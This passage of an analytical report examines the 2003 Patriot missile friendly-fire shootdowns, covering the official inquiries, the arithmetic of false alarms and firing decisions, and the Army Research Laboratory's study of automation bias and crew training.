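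Ratification requires a person to approve the machine's proposed action. On Hawley's account, nobody in the command post did that on 2 April. The tactical director approved getting ready, but the command was given without considering the system's mode, and it unintentionally caused the launch. The Tornado shootdown was a different failure, because the official accounts describe a crew choosing to launch.

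However, the command post accepted the computer's label and, on the published evidence, did not check it independently. The operators grew more confident because a second battery reported the same missile. But two Patriot radars running similar software in the same electronic clutter can make the same mistake, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than, say, satellite detection of a launch. Riggs's sources mentioned "further corroboration" that a missile was coming but did not describe it. If it came from outside the Patriot network, the operators had better grounds for their belief than the Central Command summary suggests.

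The summary also allows a harsher reading of the order, since Central Command wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". If the director meant to fire as soon as possible, automatic mode only removed the last button press, and the case looks much more like a person approving a wrong label. Even then, automatic mode removed the seconds in which Echo's crew might have looked at the flight data.

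Hawley's reading is more convincing. The Army's board faulted the director for failing to stop the engagement, which would be an odd first criticism of an officer who had deliberately ordered it. A recording of the command post's voice traffic could still prove Hawley wrong, for instance if it showed that the director went on to tell Echo to engage.

The case of the other F/A-18 shows that operators could make a substantive decision that night. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the jet's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet returned safely to the carrier. Riggs's sources said that Alpha had more time because it was farther to the rear. Its officers also had information to examine and were evidently willing to delay obeying an order. Alpha's launchers must also have been on standby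 or under manual control, because otherwise the battery could have fired while the officers were examining the data.

The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and was authorized to fire on its own, but its crew no longer trusted the system and held fire. The symbols were believed to be friendly aircraft. Nobody had repaired the fault overnight, so the crew's distrust probably prevented further launches.

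These episodes do not prove that the same check would have saved White. Flight data would have exposed the mistake if the computer had mislabeled his jet, because the data would have shown an aircraft's speed. But if interference had created a false track with a missile's speed, the data would have seemed to confirm that it was a missile. An IFF query might also have failed in that case, because a reply from the real jet might not have been matched to a false track elsewhere in the sky. Alpha's success suggests that flight data could expose at least some of the errors, but Echo's track had come with a launch point, an impact point and a second battery's agreement.

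### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The self-destruct command made it possible to do so after the launch, and according to Hawley, the board found that there was enough evidence by then to justify it.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was reliable.

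The timing supports Hawley. If White had less than ten seconds between seeing the launch and being hit, the director had about as long to notice that missiles were in the air, work out that the target was an aircraft, and get an abort order to the battery. The launch might have surprised an officer who had meant only to get ready. But it would not have seemed like a mistake until someone doubted the label, because everyone believed that an Iraqi missile was about to hit Echo.

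The board had more information than the public does and may have had a specific warning in mind, such as friendly aircraft on the screen near the supposed missile. Riggs's sources said the radars clearly showed friendly aircraft in the region. That would have been a reason to check before raising the launchers, though it would have been much harder to act on during a flight of a few seconds. Because the battalion's recorders were broken, the board would also have had to rely heavily on other data and people's memories to establish what the director could have seen.

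Central Command decided that "no disciplinary action was warranted", its spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post. White's father, a former Air Force pilot who had flown in Vietnam, also opposed punishment and said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Pentagon investigators had suspected by May 2003 that Patriot had mistaken both jets for missiles, according to press reports collected on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White*, but the summary took more than 20 months to appear. Frushour said the delay was due to a review of the findings that General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had requested. She did not know what the review had concluded, and Central Command did not explain publicly why it disagreed with the Army's board.

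## What the Defense Science Board concluded, and the arithmetic of false alarms

In June 2003, while the military inquiries were still under way, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, Michael Wynne, commissioned an outside study of the shootdowns, according to SpaceNews. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent technical advice, carried out the study through a task force that worked from August 2003 to June 2004. The full report is secret, and only a short summary, Defense Science Board (2005), is public.

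The task force called Patriot's defense against missiles "a substantial success". It linked the shootdowns to poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between air defense systems, and a largely automatic way of working that the Army had trained its operators to trust. Only the last concerns whether operators approved what the machine had decided. The summary also gives the numbers of friendly flights and Iraqi missiles, which help show how far an operator could rely on a missile symbol.

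### Who briefed the task force

Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, led the task force. Seven of the other eight members were consultants or worked for defense companies. The task force met in closed session, as the Department of Defense had announced in a public notice, *Defense Science Board* (2003).

Michael Eison, who worked in the Army office responsible for Patriot and was also the task force's government adviser, gave five of the seven briefings at the first meeting, including those on Patriot's performance and on the friendly fire investigations. The task force later heard from the Army's inspector general, Air Force investigators, Central Command and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon. The National Security Agency briefed it on the security of Mode 4, the encrypted identification signal.

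Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, spoke at three meetings. His topics included a ban on moving data in and out of the war zone and Pentagon rules that limited how systems could match their tracks. This suggests that regulations, as well as missing equipment, kept Patriot batteries isolated.

The published list of briefings includes no British investigator, no one identified as a member of a firing crew, and no talk on human factors. The console software came up only at the last meeting, when a member of the task force discussed it. The group therefore had much better access to the equipment's history than to what the operators saw and thought.

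The Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) reports that the task force's instructions included understanding the causes of every fratricide in the war. The summary describes "a complex chain of events and failures" and notes that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

Readers of the summary can check very little because its three-page main text gives no failure rate for Mode 4, no count of false alarms and no record of which mode each battery was using. The degree of automation is also unclear. The summary calls the operating protocol "largely automatic", but Hawley quotes an unclassified recommendation from the full report to move away from a "fully automated philosophy". John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org called the unclassified material "pretty vague" in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Board members declined to be interviewed for that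 article.

### Nine missiles, eight confirmed intercepts

Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among Coalition forces. A few weeks earlier, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) had claimed that all nine missiles were destroyed.

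Critics had reason to be wary of such figures, because the Army had cut its claim of Scud warheads destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War from 45 to 24. MIT physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he would accept the new claims only if he could see the data. He also noted that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were much easier to hit than Scuds. The task force partly agreed, because these missiles were slow and did not break up in flight. But it thought that their short range, and the wish to destroy any chemical warheads at high altitude, had made interception harder.

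According to the Arms Control Association, the Army air defense command counted at least 23 missiles fired by Iraq, including cruise missiles. Patriots engaged nine and did not engage the other 14. Four of the 14 were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the remaining nine that Patriots did not engage, though its history implied that at least three were not heading for anything that needed protection.

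### Identification, isolation and automation

The task force wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It recommended that the Pentagon repair Mode 4 and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Such a corridor could have protected the Tornado even if its transponder was not working, as long as the Patriot crew knew where the corridor was.

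The task force found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's Aegis warships could not reliably exchange data or recognize when two of them were tracking the same object. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its own battalion as its closest contact. In December 2004, the Army announced that it was adding satellite radios to battalion command posts to connect them with the higher headquarters that identify aircraft and authorize engagements.

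The task force also thought that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited this war poorly. A largely automatic system made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries had engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft had made some 41,000 flights. The task force wanted "more operator involvement and control", which would require new software, displays and training. According to Hawley, the full report also called for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

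Raytheon stressed the other two problems. Its spokesman, Guy Shields, told MIT Technology Review that identification and situational awareness "transcend just the Patriot", a phrase from the summary. Shields also told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. His statement is compatible with the criticism of automation, because the task force objected to the design itself.

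Better identification would have helped most in the Tornado case. It might not have saved Lieutenant White's F/A-18 if, as Hawley later wrote, the computer was following a false track. MIT Technology Review reports that two PAC-3 interceptors hit his aircraft, which fits that account. But according to the summary, his aircraft was mistaken for a ballistic missile.

Better information from outside might have helped in both cases. On 2 April it would have had to come from a different kind of sensor, because a second Patriot radar had made the same mistake. A radar plane that detected two Navy jets and no missile would have given the operators a reason to doubt that a missile was coming.

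More operator control would have given someone a chance to act on a doubt, though it would not have corrected either label. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 lost that chance when the launchers came up to ready in automatic mode. But without outside information, an operator with more control might still have fired. The task force's remedies therefore depend on one another. Better identification reduces wrong labels, better links help expose the rest, and operator control lets a person stop the shot. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, thought that operators could have more say without much delay, and that commanders should tell them which aircraft to expect.

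### How rare errors produce many false alarms

The figure of 41,000 flights matches the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), which lists 41,404 sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft, over the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April. Dividing 41,000 by the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged gives 4,556 friendly sorties per missile. The task force rounded this to 4,000 to one.

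Suppose that the computer sometimes labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, and that it labels all nine real missiles correctly. If p is the chance of a wrong label on any one sortie, then:

share of alarms that are false = 41,000p ÷ (41,000p + 9)

| Friendly sorties labeled as missiles | False alarms in the war | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
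| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 205 | 96% |

A computer that handled 99.98 percent of friendly sorties correctly would still have been wrong in half of its alarms. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. When real targets are very rare, even a small error rate among everything else can produce as many false alarms as true ones. Halving that error rate would still leave a third of the alarms false.

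The same effect explains how people could describe Patriot's record so differently. Two wrong firings in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, which sounds very safe. But by Hawley's count, US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so two wrong ones are 18 percent of the total. The rate per sortie is a pilot's average risk on a flight, while the rate per engagement is closer to what a commander needs to know before trusting the next shot.

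Neither figure is the error rate for alarms, because crews did not fire at every missile symbol. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* reports that false missile tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. CBS News found that the computers usually corrected these mistakes themselves. If operators saw 200 false alarms during the war and nine real missiles, about 96 percent of the missile symbols would have been false, even though most of the firings were right.

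The count of 11 engagements is uncertain too. It seems to leave out the false track that a battery engaged automatically about 12 hours before the Tornado was shot down. Adding it would make three wrong firings out of 12, or 25 percent. CBS News also gives three out of 12, but describes all three as involving friendly planes, so its count probably includes the F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to but the battery didn't fire at. One of the task force's briefings covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys. Some may have been second shots at the same target, or shots by other countries' batteries.

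Sorties are also an imperfect measure of the chances for error. About 40 percent of the sorties in the Air Force count were flown by tankers and transport planes, many of which may have stayed away from Patriot radars. The count also leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters. But several batteries could see the same aircraft, and the task force put the number of possible observations in the millions. If each of 60 batteries had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations.

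The better measure depends on the fault. A dead transponder fails every query from every battery, so counting those queries as separate chances would make the system look more reliable than it was. Radar interference may come and go within one flight, so the number of observations is more useful for that fault. More radars did mean more opportunities for a mistake. MIT Technology Review took the task force to be suggesting that the Army had deployed too many batteries, but the summary contains no such criticism.

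### Two labels with different records

Combining the 11 engagements hides a difference between the two missile labels:

| Computer's label | Right | Wrong | Share wrong | Range of true error rates that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Anti-radiation missile | 0 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| Both | 9 | 2 | 18% | 2% to 52% |

The standard 95 percent confidence intervals in the last column are very wide. A single firing on the anti-radiation label is almost no evidence of how often that label was wrong. If the automatic shot before the Tornado shootdown was also fired at a supposed ballistic missile, the ballistic missile label's record becomes nine right and two wrong.

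The stronger evidence against the anti-radiation label is that aircraft usually launch these missiles, and the Iraqi air force never flew. By the Air Force's count, coalition aircraft used 408 anti-radiation missiles of one American type. A missile correctly labeled as anti-radiation would therefore most likely have been American, like the one the F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar.

Iraq had about 325 combat aircraft at the start of the war, but the U.S. Air Force had rated their overall capability as low. The people who wrote the self-defense rule therefore had reason to expect very few real attacks of this kind.

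### When firing is the better choice

An alarm can be false and still be worth acting on, because ignoring a real missile may be much worse than shooting at a mistake. Let q be the chance that the track is a real enemy missile, given everything the crew knows. Let M be the harm that a shot would prevent if the missile is real, and A the harm that a shot would do if the track is false. Firing causes less expected harm when:

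q × M > (1 − q) × A

which is the same as:

q > A ÷ (A + M)

Suppose that shooting down a ballistic missile heading for troops would save 20 lives and that a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing is the better choice whenever q, the probability that the label is right, is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 percent. If the label is right nine times in ten, as in the ballistic missile firings, holding fire loses an average of 18 lives (0.9 × 20) and firing loses 0.2 (0.1 × 2). The result hardly depends on the exact numbers, because at 90 percent firing is better unless a lost aircraft is more than nine times as bad as a missed missile.

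The figure of twenty lives may be far too low or too high. The first Iraqi missile that a Patriot intercepted was heading toward a camp with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters, according to Riggs. But several Iraqi cruise missiles that Patriot did not stop caused no casualties, according to the Arms Control Association.

For the anti-radiation label, suppose planners had expected one real Iraqi attack on a Patriot radar during the whole war, and nine friendly aircraft wrongly given that label. That makes q 10 percent, which is a high estimate. The harm from a missed missile is also likely to be smaller, because the weapon homes on a radar that has no crew. The American missile that hit a Patriot radar injured nobody. But losing the radar leaves the troops nearby exposed for a while, so suppose the expected harm is four deaths. Firing would then lead to 1.8 deaths on average (0.9 × 2) and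 holding fire to 0.4 (0.1 × 4), so the crew should hold fire.

A defender of the self-defense rule would dispute the figure of four lives. Losing the radar could open the way for a chemical attack on a crowded base, which could kill far more people. If more than 18 would die, the calculation favors firing even when there is only a 10 percent chance that the target is a missile. This fear was reasonable in Kuwait on 23 March, but the argument is weaker where other batteries cover the same area.

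Crews also had a third option, which was to check first. A check is worth making when the friendly lives it is likely to save outweigh the risk of losing the intercept. If d is the chance that a check exposes a false alarm, and r the chance that the delay lets a real missile through, the condition is:

(1 − q) × d × A > q × r × M

Suppose checking the flight data exposes half of all false alarms. For the ballistic missile in the example, the check saves 0.1 lives on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 2), while each percentage point of risk that the delay loses the intercept means 0.18 more deaths on average (0.9 × 0.01 × 20). The check is therefore worth making only if that risk is below about 0.6 percent. Some Iraqi rockets left a crew only 90 seconds, so few checks would meet that standard. For the anti-radiation label, the check saves 0.9 lives on average and the delay could lose at most 0.4, so the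 check is worth making even if the delay is certain to lose the intercept.

Quick approval can therefore be a sensible policy for the ballistic missile label, but an operator who follows it is only approving the computer's choice. The commanders who set the policy made the real decision, if anyone did, and they needed to know roughly how often the label was wrong. The same calculation does not support quick approval for the anti-radiation label, although the self-defense rule allowed it.

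This defense of quick approval depends on a ballistic missile symbol being right nine times in ten. That was the rate among firings, but the rate among alarms was probably lower. If there were 200 false alarms to nine real ones, q falls to about 4 percent, below the 9 percent needed to justify firing, and a check is worthwhile whatever the delay. But many false tracks had no aircraft near them, and a shot at empty sky wastes only interceptors, which cost up to $2 million each. If one false alarm in ten put an aircraft at risk, a mistaken shot would cause an average loss of 0.2 lives, and firing would be justified whenever q was above 1 percent.

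But the Army could not have kept that up for long. Firing two interceptors at each of 200 false alarms would have used 400, and according to Arms Control Today, the Army had received just over 50 PAC-3s by the end of 2002, though it had more of the older missiles. Crews had to ignore most false alarms in any case. How much they could trust the remaining alarms depends on how long each symbol stayed on the screen and how many had aircraft nearby, and the task force published neither figure.

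## How Patriot crews became monitors: the Army Research Laboratory's study

The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust a largely automatic system, but its public summary does not explain how this happened. The most detailed explanation comes from a study that the psychologist John Hawley led at the Army Research Laboratory. Hawley's team concluded that over about two decades the crew's job had changed from running engagements to watching a computer run them, while the Army kept training and staffing crews for the old job.

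### The Patriot Vigilance project

Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defense school. Hawley and Mares (2007) write in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that the official inquiries had convinced Vane that human performance was part of the problem. In the spring of 2004 he emailed the laboratory to ask how crews could be alert at the right moment, describing their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

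Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation", and thought they had not understood what their screens were showing. He did not want another step-by-step review of the two shootdowns, because the official boards had already done that. According to Hawley, the general wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were "almost inevitable".

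The team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. In October they briefed Vane and recommended that the Army rethink the automation and the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. It continued under Vane's successor and led to a series of public reports.

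### How automatic mode became normal

Early air defense crews simply fired at any aircraft that threatened them or the area they were protecting. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the 1950s commanders tried to assign each target to the most suitable unit, and computers gradually took over parts of that work. Hawley and colleagues describe a command system called Missile Minder that recommended which unit should engage which target and could send out the orders itself. Patriot's designers put similar logic into the battery's own computer.

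In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode's engagement logic from Safeguard, a missile defense system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the battle without human input. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have mattered little. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where its computer is more likely to misidentify objects.

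The designers included automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War battles. In that mode, operators could let the computer run the engagement or take over from it, but they had few opportunities to influence how it reached its decisions.

While Patriot was in development, some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting. But studies that Hawley worked on found the computer's rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they broke down in unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley writes that when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. He cites no document for this guidance or for the link with Safeguard, though he was working on Patriot at the time.

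The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view of automatic mode. Patriot crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each step. Afterward there were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot had not shot any down. Hawley recalls that the Army left the war "very full of itself" and says this complacency led it to rely too much on automatic mode.

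The Army's confidence had a weak basis, since the Army later cut its claim of Scud warheads destroyed by almost half. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have revealed little about the danger to friendly aircraft, because watching the computer engage a ballistic missile only shows a crew whether it can recognize one. Somebody has to count the errors among thousands of ordinary flights to learn how often the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

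According to Hawley, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the war, though he does not say by how much. The change in doctrine also appears in the Army's 1997 field manual, where it told Patriot officers to plan on automatic mode against ballistic missiles. This made automatic operation normal for what had become Patriot's main job, though it did not strictly contradict the 1984 guidance, which the Army wrote when Patriot could engage only aircraft. By 2003, crews were engaging ballistic missiles in what Hawley and colleagues call a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

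Hawley describes Patriot operators becoming monitors "by degrees", as engineers added automation to deal with harder threats. Nobody seems to have decided on the change at any one point. The staff of MANPRINT, the Army's program for checking that soldiers could use its equipment, kept looking at controls, display symbols and questionnaires as though people still ran Patriot by hand. Hawley belonged to the MANPRINT community and includes it in his criticism.

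### From leftover tasks to automation bias

The team explained the shootdowns with a causal model, a diagram that traces them back to decisions made years earlier. It starts with "undisciplined automation", which means automating parts of a job without considering the effect on the people who do the rest. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the crew whatever the computer could not handle, including noticing when it had mislabeled a track. According to Hawley, the designers and testers paid little attention to what these leftover tasks were or whether people could do them. They also did not work out how the tasks would affect training, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.

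Hawley and colleagues describe two ways in which leftover tasks can make a bad job. First, the job may demand too much or too little. Even highly motivated people find it hard to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Second, the tasks may not fit together, so the operator never forms a good mental model of how the system turns what it detects into action. An operator who rarely classifies tracks gets little practice at it, but must do it quickly and well when the computer is wrong.

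Designers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the computer gets it wrong. Researchers call this the Catch-22 of supervisory control.

The next link in the model is the Army's failure to deal openly with the computer's errors. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and neither training nor operating procedures covered it. According to Hawley, the Army assumed operators could make up for these errors but never tested this assumption. He leaves open whether anyone told the units. If nobody did, the crews had little reason to doubt the computer; otherwise, the units' own commanders share the responsibility for doing so little about the problem.

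Hawley also blames a culture of firing early and trusting the system "without question". Patriot's reputation from 1991 encouraged this culture, and users still believed that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. An operator who believes this has no reason to check a track's flight data once the system has labeled it.

Training by rote drill made the problem worse, as did assigning inexperienced people to key positions, which Hawley says happened in both the batteries' vans and the battalion command posts. In the model, the result was automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead operators to stop watching closely, or to accept the computer's recommendation without weighing it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fit the second description better, since they noticed the symbol and sent an IFF query before firing.

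### What the drills left out

The Army's board of inquiry contrasted the "rote drills" in Patriot training with "the exercise of high-level judgment", and wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise a crew needed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up a battery, move it and set it up again. Moving a battery consists of known steps in a known order, and an instructor can time each one. An air battle has no fixed order, so a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

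Hawley's reports use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge to show what the crews lacked. Operating a console takes skill, and following a checklist means applying rules. Working out that a supposed missile is a jet returning to land takes knowledge of how the system fails and of what else is in the sky. Drills build skill and teach rules, but they can also make a crew overconfident, because soldiers who perform them well believe they are ready for combat.

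The board had also objected to the "limited standard" of the crews' training. Hawley and Mares identify this standard as Table VIII, a stage in the Army's certification of Patriot crews. In the battalion program they describe, Tables I to IV cover basic skills, V to VIII intermediate and IX to XII advanced. Experts interviewed for the project often said that Table VIII amounted to a "learners permit". A crew at that level could cope when things were what they seemed, but in both shootdowns they were not. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had passed Table VIII, this could explain why the British board called the crew "fully trained" even though it had never learned to recognize false alarms.

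US Patriot operators also qualified quickly compared with people in similar jobs:

| Job | Time needed to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US civilian air traffic controller for flights between airports | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues compiled the US Patriot figures from interviews after the war, and the experts' estimates varied. The Israeli and air traffic figures include long periods of supervised work.

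Soldiers training for the assistant's seat took a 19-week course, but more than half of it dealt with maintenance. At 40 hours a week, the rest comes to less than 380 hours. They also needed at least four months of learning on the job to qualify, which adds about 690 hours. For a soldier who qualified that quickly, the total is under 1,100 hours, roughly a fifth of the 5,000 that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman considers the minimum for turning a beginner into an entry-level expert. At the same rate, the Israeli officer's 31 months come to about 5,400 hours.

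Israel also chose its battalion tactical directors from battery crews and trained them for six more weeks. Operators who failed a periodic test came off alert duty. This comparison is relevant to the loss of the F/A-18, which followed a tactical director's order, but the public accounts do not give that officer's experience. The figures Hawley and colleagues give show that other organizations thought this kind of work took much longer to learn, but the researchers do not compare accident rates or claim that the Israelis had found the right length of training.

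An Army briefing on the lessons of the war identified a different gap in the crews' abilities. Tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to a July 2003 report on the briefing in Government Executive. Even a crew that distrusted the computer would have needed those skills, because an officer needs some idea of where friendly aircraft are likely to be to recognize that a missile symbol is really a returning bomber.

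### When the crew adds nothing to the computer's judgment

Hawley concludes from these findings and his long experience with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If operators can't tell a correct label from a wrong one, they will approve both. The button press then delays the shot without making it more likely to be right. Such a battery may be at level 5 on Sheridan's scale of automation, where the computer needs approval, but it will fire at the same targets as if it had acted alone.

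On this view, switching from automatic to semi-automatic mode would not be enough. It would have prevented the accidental launch on 2 April, because readying the launchers would no longer have fired them. But if the officers had needed to press a button to fire, they might well have pressed it, since they all believed a missile was coming.

Hawley makes a similar criticism of the military's requirement for "positive human control" over automated weapons. He and his colleagues define this as deciding whether to fire through conscious problem solving rather than uncritically accepting the computer's advice, which is close to what this report calls a substantive decision. In practice, he writes, officials have been satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

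The false alarms of 2003 count against the strict thesis that crews approved everything the computer proposed. With hundreds of false missile symbols reported, such crews should have made far more than two or three wrong firings, so something was separating most of the false tracks from the real ones.

CBS News found that the computer usually corrected these mistakes itself, so the crews may only have had to wait. If so, we can learn little about their judgment from the numbers. But Alpha Battery's officers avoided shooting down the second F/A-18 on 2 April by checking its flight data first. They worked within the same Army training system and culture as the crews in the two fatal engagements, so Hawley's description fits those engagements better than it fits every Patriot crew in the war.

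In 2004 Hawley's team had asked for more expert crews, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. People are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods and then taking over immediately, and he called reliable supervision of a complex system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, more training would have helped the crews catch some wrong labels, but the Army would still have needed to make wrong labels rarer or restrict what a crew could shoot at based on a label.

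This is also why Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. In his view they did what the Army had trained them to do, and the causes went back to choices that software engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. He names no individuals, but his argument does not excuse everyone who came before the crews. Anyone who knew that Patriot misclassified tracks and still let units treat it as infallible had far more time to consider the danger than the soldiers in the van.

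### How well the explanation holds up

The study worked backward from two accidents whose outcomes were already known. Its model describes conditions across the whole Patriot force, so it cannot explain why these two engagements went wrong when most did not. Hawley accepts a version of this point, writing that specialists in his field are very good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with automation but very weak at predicting when or how often.

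Both Vane and Hawley had a view on the question before the project started. Vane suspected too much trust in automation, and Hawley notes that automation bias covers the concerns Vane had raised. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and returned to the subject of human control in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). His earlier work gave him a stake in the conclusion, but it also means that he did not invent the explanation after the accidents.

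A more serious gap is the lack of public evidence about what the operators were thinking. Hawley describes the model as broad and conceptual, and deliberately leaves out a step-by-step account of their actions. He also quotes from classified inquiry reports, so outsiders cannot check the context of those quotations. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have trusted the computer too much, but a more skeptical crew, with a minute or less to act and no IFF reply, might have fired as well.

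Other investigators support several parts of the explanation, though not all of them used separate evidence. McCarthy's summary of the Royal Air Force board's criticism of firing doctrine and training matches Hawley's description of the culture almost word for word. Hawley puts the words in quotation marks but gives no source. The British and American inquiries shared information openly, so both versions may come from the same documents or interviews.

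The findings of a Defense Science Board task force are a better check on Hawley's conclusions. The task force finished gathering evidence in June 2004, when Hawley's team was just starting work, and its published list of briefings includes no talk on human factors. It still concluded that operators needed more control and harder training. SpaceNews reported that the task force thought Patriot had "too much autonomy". But it had heard from some of the Army's own investigators, so it also had earlier work to draw on.

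The Army's 2003 briefing is the most independent support for the idea that crews had lost important skills, because it predates both studies. It also recommended operating the systems manually. However, much of the briefing concerned equipment. Government Executive reported that it described electronic identification as having "low reliability", with "too many points of failure". Too many queries could overload an aircraft's transponder, and some units lacked continuous access to the shared picture of the airspace. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, likewise thought the basic difficulty was combining data from many different sensors.

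These explanations are compatible with Hawley's. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado even if the crew had had the same training, so the Army's culture and training could not have caused that accident alone. They help explain why the crew was unlikely to notice that the equipment had failed.

The model fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well. Automation bias can explain why the command post believed the missile was real, but by Hawley's own account, the launch resulted from an order that the tactical director had not meant as permission to fire. An officer who doubted the symbol could have made the same mistake while getting ready and waiting for more information. The training part of the model applies more directly, since practice with unexpected situations might have taught the director to check the battery's mode before raising its launchers.

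## What tests, exercises and reports had shown before the war

The Army assumed that if Patriot's computer mislabeled an aircraft, the crew would notice. Before the invasion began on 20 March 2003, officials had evidence that the computer and the IFF equipment made mistakes, and researchers had warned that people are poor at supervising automatic systems. The public record contains no test of whether a Patriot crew could catch a wrong label in the time it had. Some of the evidence is in documents from before the war, but some comes only from people who described it after they knew about the shootdowns.

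### Evidence that the equipment made mistakes

The most direct warning came from operational tests, in which soldiers use a weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified tracks in these tests, though he gave no dates or error rates. The developers evidently knew about the problem, because they kept looking for technical solutions, such as greater use of artificial intelligence, but the crews' training did not cover it.

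*Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) described how the Army's test command would test an upgrade in May and June of that year. The upgrade included new software to recognize anti-radiation missiles, and aircraft that might carry them, partly by their flight profiles. A later version of this function presumably mislabeled the Tornado.

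The Army required the computer to classify a minimum percentage of objects correctly, though the figure is secret. For anti-radiation missiles, the testers would count how many simulated missiles the computer recognized. Broad classification criteria help raise that count. A computer that labeled every fast, descending object as an anti-radiation missile would get a perfect score, and its mistakes would appear only in the results for other objects.

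A separate requirement limited "erroneous engagements", but the Army put off testing it until newer software was ready. The requirement covered decoys, "spurious targets", artillery shells and friendly missiles, but did not list friendly aircraft. However, the testers would separately check whether the computer correctly identified aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown. Philip Coyle approved the plan as the Pentagon's head of operational testing, and criticized Patriot's automation after the shootdowns.

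The plan called for 188 hostile aircraft and 28 friendly ones, or about seven hostile for each friendly. In the war, Iraq's air force never flew and friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. So few friendly aircraft could reveal only a very common fault. If the computer mislabeled one friendly aircraft in ten, the chance that it would still get all 28 right is:

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

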